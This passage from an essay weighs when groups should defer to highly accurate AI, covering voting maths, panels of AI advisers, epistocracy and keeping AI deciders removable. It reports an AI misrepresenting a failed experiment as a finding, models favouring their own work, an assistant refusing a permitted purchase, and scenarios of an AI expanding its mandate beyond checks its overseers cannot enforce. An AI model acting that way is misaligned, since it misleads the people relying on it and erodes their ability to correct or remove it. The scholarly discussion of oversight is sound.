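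The best model gained the least from an added doctor. Zöller and colleagues caution that their cases may overstate the benefit, because the platform's editors may have favoured instructive cases over routine ones. Even the best of these models missed the right diagnosis about a third of the time, leaving doctors many errors to correct. With an AI that is right 99% of the time, even perfect colleagues could add only one percentage point. Combining people and AI is most promising on tasks where the two are about equally accurate, as professional forecasters and the best bots were in summer 2026.

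### Whether an AI has one competence

An average accuracy of 99% can hide large differences between kinds of question. Suppose an AI is right 99.9% of the time on nine questions out of ten and 90.9% of the time on the tenth. People who are each right 60% of the time should then need a lead of 18 votes to overrule it on the easier questions, but only six on the harder ones. A group that always requires a lead of 12 will overrule the AI too often on the easier questions and too rarely on the harder ones.

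Some kinds of questions that are hard for an AI may be easy for people. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge. One question shows a picture of several coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four that test the same ability, so the researchers could see whether a model that got one right also got the other three right.

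The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. But when they had to get a whole family of questions right on repeated tries, they succeeded with only 85.8% of families on average. Each could solve something in every family within four tries, so none lacked the ability altogether. Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers came from questions about what was in a picture, and extra reasoning time helped much less with these than with text questions.

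The figures from Kelly and colleagues show that a model's average on advanced tests is a poor guide to whose opinion should count on a simple visual question. They don't measure how often models fail on simple questions in general, because the researchers built the families from questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong.

Which AI is best depends on the subject. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into an overall index, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics tests but scored 164 on software engineering, where Fable scored 167. A group that follows its most competent AI would need to follow different AIs for different subjects.

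Epoch also gave models some of its own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Astra and Fable 5.1 both met 65% of the requirements on average. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart in one try, and Epoch has partly automated that task. But when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, it included too much information.

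In a later round with newer models, Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the employee standard. The top two, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, were roughly level on the index but 17 points apart on Epoch's own work. These grades measure how much of a task a model did well enough, so they do not translate into the probability p in the voting model. But they suggest that a group should measure an AI's competence on the kind of decision the group faces.

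### How less able people can check a more able adviser

A person who is a poor judge of the whole question may still be good at spotting particular mistakes. In one of Epoch's tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment on other models but set their output-length limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone who couldn't have designed the experiment could still notice the missing answers and ask why they were missing.

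A checker of this kind doesn't need the power to overrule the AI. Suppose the AI is right 99% of the time, and a checker raises an alarm on half of its wrong answers and 5% of its right ones. Only about 9% of the alarms are justified, so the group would make more errors if it reversed the AI's answer at every alarm. If it instead investigates each alarm thoroughly enough to find the truth, it halves the error rate to 0.5% while investigating only about one case in 18. Someone who votes with a competence of 0.6 is a much less efficient checker, because they disagree with 40% of the AI's right answers.

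This works only if the group can settle the cases it investigates, for example by running another test or consulting a specialist. The AI cannot safely settle them itself. Hong found that models tended to choose their own output over better work by people, so an AI that judges disputes over its own answers may reject valid corrections.

Checkers also need to know when to abstain. Karge (2026), in *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination*, studies voters who learn how reliable they are from feedback on practice questions and then vote only if they are confident enough that they are better than chance. Someone who starts with no idea of their own competence and gets three of five practice questions right should be about 65% confident that they are better than chance. They would vote if the required confidence were 50% and abstain if it were 75%.

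Such abstention removes weak voters while many others keep some influence. Karge contrasts this with systems in which people hand their votes to someone they consider more able. A few delegates may then collect so many votes that the group loses the benefit of independent opinions, as also happens when too many voters copy one AI. But Karge assumes that each voter's reliability is the same on every question. To improve on an AI that is right 99% of the time, people need to recognise the particular questions on which they know better, and they can't do that from a general record of their accuracy.

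### Panels of several AIs

People can also check one AI by asking others. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers 20 AI advisers that are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, their majority would be right more than 99.999% of the time. Yet on 61% of questions, a user who saw all 20 answers would find at least two advisers on each side.

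All 20 advisers are right 12.2% of the time, and exactly one is wrong 27.0% of the time. The chance that all or all but one are wrong is negligible, so the panel splits with at least two advisers on each side the remaining 60.8% of the time. Disagreement on such a panel is therefore normal, and a user who takes it as a sign of unreliable advisers will distrust many correct answers.

Adding advisers makes both a correct majority and a visible split more likely. If each adviser is right with probability p, each new one multiplies the probability of a wrong majority by roughly 2√(p(1 − p)) and the probability of near-unanimity by roughly p. The two factors are equal when p is 0.8. Below that, the probability of near-unanimity falls faster, so in a large enough panel a split is more likely than a correct majority. This starts at six advisers if each is right 60% of the time, at 14 for 70% and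 at 32 for 75%. It never happens at 80% or above. A split panel can still have a correct majority, so these sizes are not a reason to stop adding advisers.

#### Reading a split vote

A user can learn more from the size of the majority's lead than from the fact that the advisers disagree. If advisers are independent and each is right with probability p, the odds that the majority is right are (p/(1 − p)) raised to the power of its lead in votes. Among 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time when the vote is 8 to 6. It is therefore sensible for a user to be more cautious after a close vote.

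If the 20 advisers are each right 90% of the time, a vote of 11 to 9 still leaves odds of 81 to 1 that the majority is right. But a vote that close should occur only about once in 19,000 questions. A user who sees one has more reason to suspect that the question is unusually hard, and that the advisers' competence on it is well below 0.9, than to trust those odds.

If someone asks the same AI a question 20 times, the answers can be independent draws, but they all depend on how well that AI handles the question. If it gets a particular question wrong nine times out of ten, the majority will almost certainly be wrong. The user can't detect this from the votes, because they split just as often on a question the AI gets right nine times out of ten. Taking the majority of repeated answers can correct occasional mistakes, but it makes a mistake the AI usually makes even more likely.

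Sasahara and colleagues suggest that developers test different ways of presenting a panel's answers. A system could show every answer, add the size of the lead and an estimate of confidence, or give one combined answer and let users look up the rest. Sasahara and colleagues also recommend keeping a minority's warning of serious risk visible. Nobody has yet tested whether users respond to disagreement in the panel as expected, so the model predicts only what users will see.

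#### When agreement is a warning

Different AIs often make the same mistakes, as votes among language models have shown. In Sasahara and colleagues' simulations, shared errors made split votes less common and unanimous mistakes more common. So if a panel agrees more often than independent advisers of the same ability would, it may be less trustworthy than a panel that disagrees more, although easy questions also produce agreement.

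Suppose each of the 20 advisers is still right 90% of the time, but something misleads them all on 5% of questions, and they err independently on the rest. Users now see a split on only 27% of questions, and the majority is then almost certain to be right. When all 20 advisers agree, they are wrong 13% of the time.

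## Whether greater accuracy would entitle an AI to decide

If an AI shares a group's aims, is right more often than any person or group, and would barely improve its accuracy by adding human votes, then on accuracy alone the group should follow it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this conclusion for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. According to the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference*, he holds that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true than ours, so humanity should defer to it whenever feasible.

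High stakes strengthen the argument. If a health service faces 1,000 life-and-death decisions a year, people who are right 90% of the time make 100 fatal mistakes, and an AI that is right 99% of the time makes ten. Anyone who wants people to keep deciding has to explain why that is worth 90 lives a year. Even Estlund, a leading critic of rule by experts, accepts part of this argument, asking in *Democratic Authority* (2007) what could be stupider than voting on a life-and-death medical decision. Estlund also accepts elsewhere that if some people know what a society ought to do, that is a strong but not conclusive reason to give them the power to do it.

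Deferring to an expert can mean believing them or obeying them. A patient may believe a surgeon's diagnosis and still refuse the operation, and the surgeon must accept the refusal. Estlund defines authority as the moral power to give people duties by commanding them, and legitimacy as moral permission to issue and enforce commands because of the process that produced them. A good record is direct evidence that an adviser is worth believing, but showing that anyone has a duty to obey the adviser requires a further argument.

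### Believing an AI's verdict

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) discusses how people should treat an AI that has proved more reliable than human experts. According to "AI preemptionism", the AI's verdict replaces the user's own reasons. Lange defends the "total evidence" view, in which the verdict is a weighty reason that the user adds to the others.

The case for preemptionism rests on track records. If the AI is right more often than the user, any compromise between its verdict and the user's opinion risks making the user wrong more often. People who overrule a much better AI in a randomly chosen tenth of their disagreements lose several percentage points of accuracy.

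But a user can side with the AI every time and still learn something from their own opinion. Suppose a surgeon who is right 60% of the time consults an AI that is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. If the AI recommends an operation, the recommendation is 99.3% likely to be correct when the surgeon's own opinion agrees with it and 98.5% likely when it doesn't. If the operation is dangerous enough to require at least 99% certainty, the surgeon should operate only when the two agree. A surgeon who ignored their own opinion would be 99% sure in both cases and would operate whenever the AI recommended it.

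Lange's objections to preemptionism concern what users can't see. An AI with an excellent record may lack a fact that the user knows and assumes it has already considered. It may also not hesitate or contradict itself when a question is beyond its competence, as human experts often do. And a doctor who sets aside their own medical reasons in favor of an unexplained verdict has no reasons left for suspecting a mistake. Many current models write out their reasoning, so this last objection applies less to them than to a system that returns only a diagnosis.

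Lange proposes that users defer by default but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same error.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees.
- The user has independent reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider.

In ordinary cases this leads to the same action as preemptionism, so its value depends on how well users recognise the exceptions. Suppose that in 1% of cases a doctor knows something important that the AI does not, and that in those cases the AI is right half the time and the doctor 90% of the time. If the doctor overrules the AI in exactly those cases, overall accuracy rises from 99% to 99.4%. But if the doctor also mistakes an equal number of ordinary cases for exceptions, and is right in only 60% of them, accuracy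 falls back to 99%.

Lange sees the total evidence view as a reason for human control that doesn't depend on moral or political values, because somebody has to notice the exceptions. That reason would disappear if an AI became better than people at noticing them too. A lasting case for human decisions therefore needs a basis other than accuracy.

### Why being right does not make someone the boss

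*Epistocracy* is rule by those judged more likely to decide correctly. *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) sets out the usual argument for it. Political questions have true answers, a small elite knows them, and those who know the answers should rule, so the elite should rule. Many democrats deny that there are true answers or that an elite knows them. Estlund instead denies that knowing the answers entitles anyone to rule. Replacing the elite with an AI makes it easier to believe that the proposed ruler knows the answers, but it doesn't show that this knowledge would entitle the AI to rule.

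Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy", and asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" For example, if one religion is true, its followers may know best what the law should be, but that doesn't entitle them to rule people who reasonably doubt that the religion is true. Estlund thinks a justification for political power must be acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. A mistaken view can still qualify, but some views don't, such as those of racists who think they have a right to rule others.

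In a debate with the economist Bryan Caplan on the website Cato Unbound (2006), Estlund applied this argument to giving economists or college graduates more power. Some reasonable citizens could doubt that these groups decide better, and their doubt is enough to defeat the justification even if it is mistaken. The same citizens could accept that an AI diagnoses cancer better than any doctor, yet doubt that it is better at deciding how to tax inheritances, because nobody has an undisputed set of correct answers to test it on.

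Accuracy still matters to Estlund. If only fairness counted, a society could settle its disputes by tossing coins, since that gives no one more influence than anyone else. Democratic decisions bind people partly because the procedure does better than chance. Estlund compares this to a jury trial, where a jailer should respect even a mistaken verdict, but only because trials tend to get things right. A society should therefore choose the most accurate procedure among those that every qualified point of view can accept. The requirement of acceptability could rule out an AI that is right 99% of the time and still allow an electorate that is right 60% of the time.

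Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that "because I know best" is a much better reason for having power than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that the acceptability requirement assumes what it is meant to prove. Estlund had acknowledged in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that a majority gives orders just as a panel of experts would, and that legitimate bosses are possible. Caplan's objection is strongest where a majority's mistakes harm people who voted the other way, because they may also reasonably doubt that the majority is fit to decide.

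The philosopher Jason Brennan tries to avoid the fallacy. According to *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, he argues that uninformed and irrational voters should not have power over others, not that experts deserve it. This might justify excluding some voters, but it would not be enough to put an AI in charge. A person or electorate that is right 90% of the time is not incompetent just because an AI is right 99% of the time.

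A more practical objection is that obeying an expert helps people only if it is easier to identify the expert than to judge the question itself. According to *Authority and Expertise*, citizens of a diverse society either can't identify experts reliably or have reason to follow different ones, so no single expert has authority over them all. Kogelmann (2022), in *Finding the Epistocrats*, argues that epistocrats have no way to identify politically competent people. This is less of a problem for an AI, because researchers can test it on thousands of questions with known answers. But if the available AIs disagree about inheritance tax, citizens can't use their test scores to decide which one to follow.

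### Rule by an AI instead of an elite

Donahue (2025), in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy don't apply to rule by an AI that decides better than any people, alone or together. Some objections to human elites could fail in this way. For example, María Pía Méndez argues that well-informed citizens are too alike to know what less informed citizens want (discussed in Gibbons, 2022, *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem*), but an AI that talked to every citizen might know this better than any parliament. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued that no group has the knowledge and virtue required to rule the rest, but Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligence might meet the knowledge requirement.

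Donahue concludes that the basic flaw of epistocracy is a lack of opportunity for *collective moral achievement*. Under an AI's rule, individuals could still act well by being honest or looking after a sick neighbour, but a people could not build up a meaningful record of moral achievement together. If the AI abolished an unjust law, the citizens would live under a better law without having recognised the injustice and ended it themselves. The objection applies to every form of epistocracy, including rule by an AI that never made a mistake.

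A defender of AI rule can reply that other people may be harmed for the sake of this achievement. If an AI would end an injustice today and the citizens would take ten years to end it themselves, the victims suffer for ten years so that their fellow citizens can have the achievement. It is hard to see why the victims should accept that. Citizens might also count choosing a good AI and putting it to work as an achievement, although later generations would only inherit the arrangement.

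The reply is convincing for urgent decisions whose burdens fall on others. But Donahue's objection requires only adequate opportunity, which people can have without deciding everything. The objection is most persuasive for decisions that people can reverse and whose burdens fall mainly on those who make them, such as how a town uses its land. So even if the objection is sound, it supports reserving some decisions for people more than it supports keeping AI out of government.

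### Accurate by whose standard?

The voting model assumes that one option is right and that everyone shares the same objectives. Political questions often combine facts with values. Whether a new clinic would shorten waiting times is a factual question, but whether shorter waits for many patients matter more than better care for a few very sick ones is a question of value. People who disagree about the value question have different standards of correctness, so an AI can be highly accurate by one standard and much less accurate by another.

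Suppose an AI is right 99% of the time by its designers' standard. Some citizens have another standard, which gives the opposite answer on a fraction d of questions. If the AI errs equally often on all questions, it is right by the citizens' standard with probability 0.99(1 − d) + 0.01d. The last column of the table gives the number of independent people, each right 60% of the time by the citizens' standard, who should overrule the AI by that standard if they all disagree with it:

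| Share of questions on which the standards differ | AI right by the citizens' standard | People needed to overrule it |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 12 |
| 10% | 89.2% | 6 |
| 30% | 69.6% | 3 |
| 50% | 50.0% | 1 |

The same formula applies to an adviser who may be hostile, so a difference in values limits how far these citizens should trust the AI, even if its designers are sincere.

Somebody therefore has to choose the standard. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether experts or the people affected should decide what an AI may do. A democrat might appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem and argue that a large public is more likely than a few experts to find the right standard. Steingrüber and Baum reply that experts can use the theorem too, by voting among themselves.

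If errors are independent, a majority of 25 experts who are each right 70% of the time is right 98.3% of the time. About 440 citizens who are each right 55% of the time would match them. A public of millions would do so easily, but the experts could also enlarge their panel until both groups were almost certain to be right. The theorem then gives no strong reason to prefer either. In practice, shared errors limit the accuracy of both groups, so the comparison depends on whether the experts' shared training misleads them more often than shared prejudices mislead the public.

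Steingrüber and Baum also point out that the theorem requires an objectively right answer, while people often favor democratic approaches because reasonable people disagree about values and can't be sure that a right answer exists. Someone who favors a vote for that reason can't easily also claim that it will find the right answer.

#### Coercion without commands

A vote might still make an AI's rules legitimate, even if it doesn't make them correct. Steingrüber and Baum think the main danger is coercion, because an AI can restrict what people do without claiming any authority over them. A self-driving car can keep its passengers below a certain speed without commanding them to go slower. Similarly, an AI assistant might refuse to buy meat because its designers disapprove of it.

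Whether this is coercion depends on the alternatives. If the user can easily buy the meat in person or through another assistant, the refusal is no more coercive than a vegan shop's. It becomes coercive if that assistant is the only practical way to shop. Experts could therefore prevent coercion without giving the public a vote, by making sure that AIs with different values are always available. This works for personal assistants but not for decisions that bind everyone, since a country can't let each heir choose which inheritance tax to pay.

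Experts can also try to justify their choice without claiming certainty, for example by weighting each moral theory by how likely it is to be true and choosing the action with the highest weighted value. If option A is one point better under a theory with a 60% probability, and option B is three points better under a theory with a 40% probability, the experts should choose B under this method, because 0.4 × 3 is more than 0.6 × 1. But the result depends on how the experts compare points between theories, and the people affected may reasonably dispute that comparison too.

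Democratic methods have a similar difficulty. A society needs rules for its vote on the AI's values, and some people may reasonably reject those rules. If the society includes only values that everyone accepts, there may be too few to guide the AI. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts alone or a vote alone may not be enough, and suggest combining them. Citizens could, for example, say which considerations matter and how much, while experts or an AI work out which policy best serves those considerations. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) accepts AI-produced summaries of public opinion as a way for a society to understand itself, but argues that making them binding would take power away from the public.

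#### Setting the question

The voting model also takes the two options as given, although deciding which options to consider can matter more than picking one. A council that asks which of two hospitals to close may get the right answer without ever considering whether to close one.

With three options, whoever sets the agenda may be able to determine the result. Suppose a town can afford a clinic, a school or a road. A third of its citizens rank them in that order, a third prefer the school, then the road, then the clinic, and a third prefer the road, then the clinic, then the school. Two thirds therefore prefer the clinic to the school, two thirds the school to the road, and two thirds the road to the clinic. If the town votes between two options and then between the winner and the third option, the third option always wins. An AI that only proposed the order of votes could therefore choose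 the outcome, even though people cast every vote.

Making an AI an adviser does not by itself keep the decision with people. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) gives a historical example. Emperors of China's Tang dynasty used palace eunuchs to carry urgent military messages because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs gradually gained the power to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and with it much of the power to govern. Niu expects AI systems that select documents, summarise evidence and draft decisions to gain the same kind of influence, even if an official still signs every decision.

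### A decider that is hard to remove

To choose who makes a single decision, a group needs to compare only how likely each candidate is to be right, but to choose a permanent decider it also has to consider what happens if that decider gets worse. Suppose an AI starts at 99% accuracy and people are right 90% of the time. Each year there is a 2% chance that the AI permanently drops to 50%, perhaps because the world has changed in ways its training did not cover. If people notice within a year and replace it with an AI as accurate as the original, average accuracy stays at about 98%. If they can't notice or can't replace it, its expected accuracy falls below the people's 90% in the eleventh year and reaches 83% in the twentieth.

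Even when an AI is more accurate at the start, letting it decide remains a good choice only if people can remove it. A hospital that lets an AI settle one diagnosis can reconsider before the next patient, but a country that gives an AI control of its courts may find that nobody can take the power back.

Rost examines an arrangement with safeguards against this. A superintelligence has authority over one limited field, people can override or dismiss it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost also assumes it tries to do its job. The closest existing model is an independent central bank. Legislators can read its published reasons, question its governor and replace its leadership, and if one of these checks is weak, the others may still work. But they all depend on legislators being able to tell whether the bank is doing well. Rost argues that when an AI's abilities far exceed its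 overseers', all of these checks fail at once.

Shared errors weaken a set of checks just as they weaken a group of voters. Three checks that each miss 20% of serious failures would together miss only 0.8% if their errors were independent, but 20% if they all missed the same failures.

Rost also expects the AI's field to expand. Legislatures that see it succeed may grant it further powers through a series of individually reasonable votes. In a crisis, people may welcome its help outside its mandate and approve it afterwards. The boundaries of its field will also often be unclear. The Roman Republic gave dictators emergency powers for at most six months, and Cincinnatus resigned after sixteen days. But Roman dictators were no more intelligent than the people who expected them to return the power, so the precedent may not hold for a more intelligent AI.

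Rost acknowledges that the strongest defence of such an arrangement is that it might produce better results. People would still need a way to judge those results independently, and the AI might influence the statistics they use to do so. This problem is worse in some fields than in others. Citizens can count deaths after surgery without understanding the surgeon's methods, but they can't easily tell whether a century-long economic plan is better than one that nobody tried. Rost considers only a single AI. Several AIs could check one another, though less effectively if they made the same mistakes.

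A critic could say that rule by an AI was bound to fail Rost's tests because Rost takes them from democratic theory. Rost replies that the same tests give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but it won't persuade someone who thinks that only outcomes matter.

#### Who notices the errors

People are more likely to challenge decisions when they can see the reasons and the failures. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that decisions without understandable reasons look arbitrary even when they are correct. Conversely, efficient administration can hide wrong decisions. Niu compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digital governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI industries.

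Niu suggests that such governments deal with failures internally, before the public hears of them. Or they may have fewer failures, and records of public incidents can't show which explanation is right. To keep failures visible, Niu recommends "auditable friction", meaning deliberate delays and records that let people check what an AI showed an official and what it left out.

#### What happens to human competence

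Handing over decisions also changes the people who used to make them. Lange warns that doctors, lawyers and engineers who always defer to an AI may lose the skill to recognise its mistakes. In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai discuss a similar risk to moral judgement when people take moral advice from machines. They argue that such advice improves people's motivation when it inspires them to act morally rather than merely telling them what to do.

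Deference also reduces how much new information people get. *Dangers of deference* points out that people who expect to defer have less reason to find things out for themselves. They may then stop noticing the unusual facts that would have justified an exception. And if the AI makes every decision, people see only the results of the options it chose, which makes it harder to learn whether their own choices would have turned out better.

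The loss of skill can make an arrangement permanent even if people keep the formal right to end it. In the example of the AI that may deteriorate, the group should take back control in the eleventh year, when the AI's expected accuracy falls below the people's 90%. But if the people's own accuracy has fallen to 70% for lack of practice, the AI remains the better choice until the 45th year. By then the AI's accuracy is more likely than not to have already dropped to 50%.

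A group can slow this decline by having people judge a random sample of cases before they see the AI's verdict. If the AI's verdict still settles those cases, the exercise takes time but doesn't reduce accuracy. Where the right answer later becomes known, the group can also check whether people are still good enough to take over. If people decide a tenth of the cases themselves, they get practice with real responsibility, but if they are 90% accurate and the AI is 99% accurate, overall accuracy falls by 0.9 percentage points. For the health service with 1,000 life-and-death decisions a year, that would mean nine more deaths, so it would do better to have people practise on cases with lower stakes.
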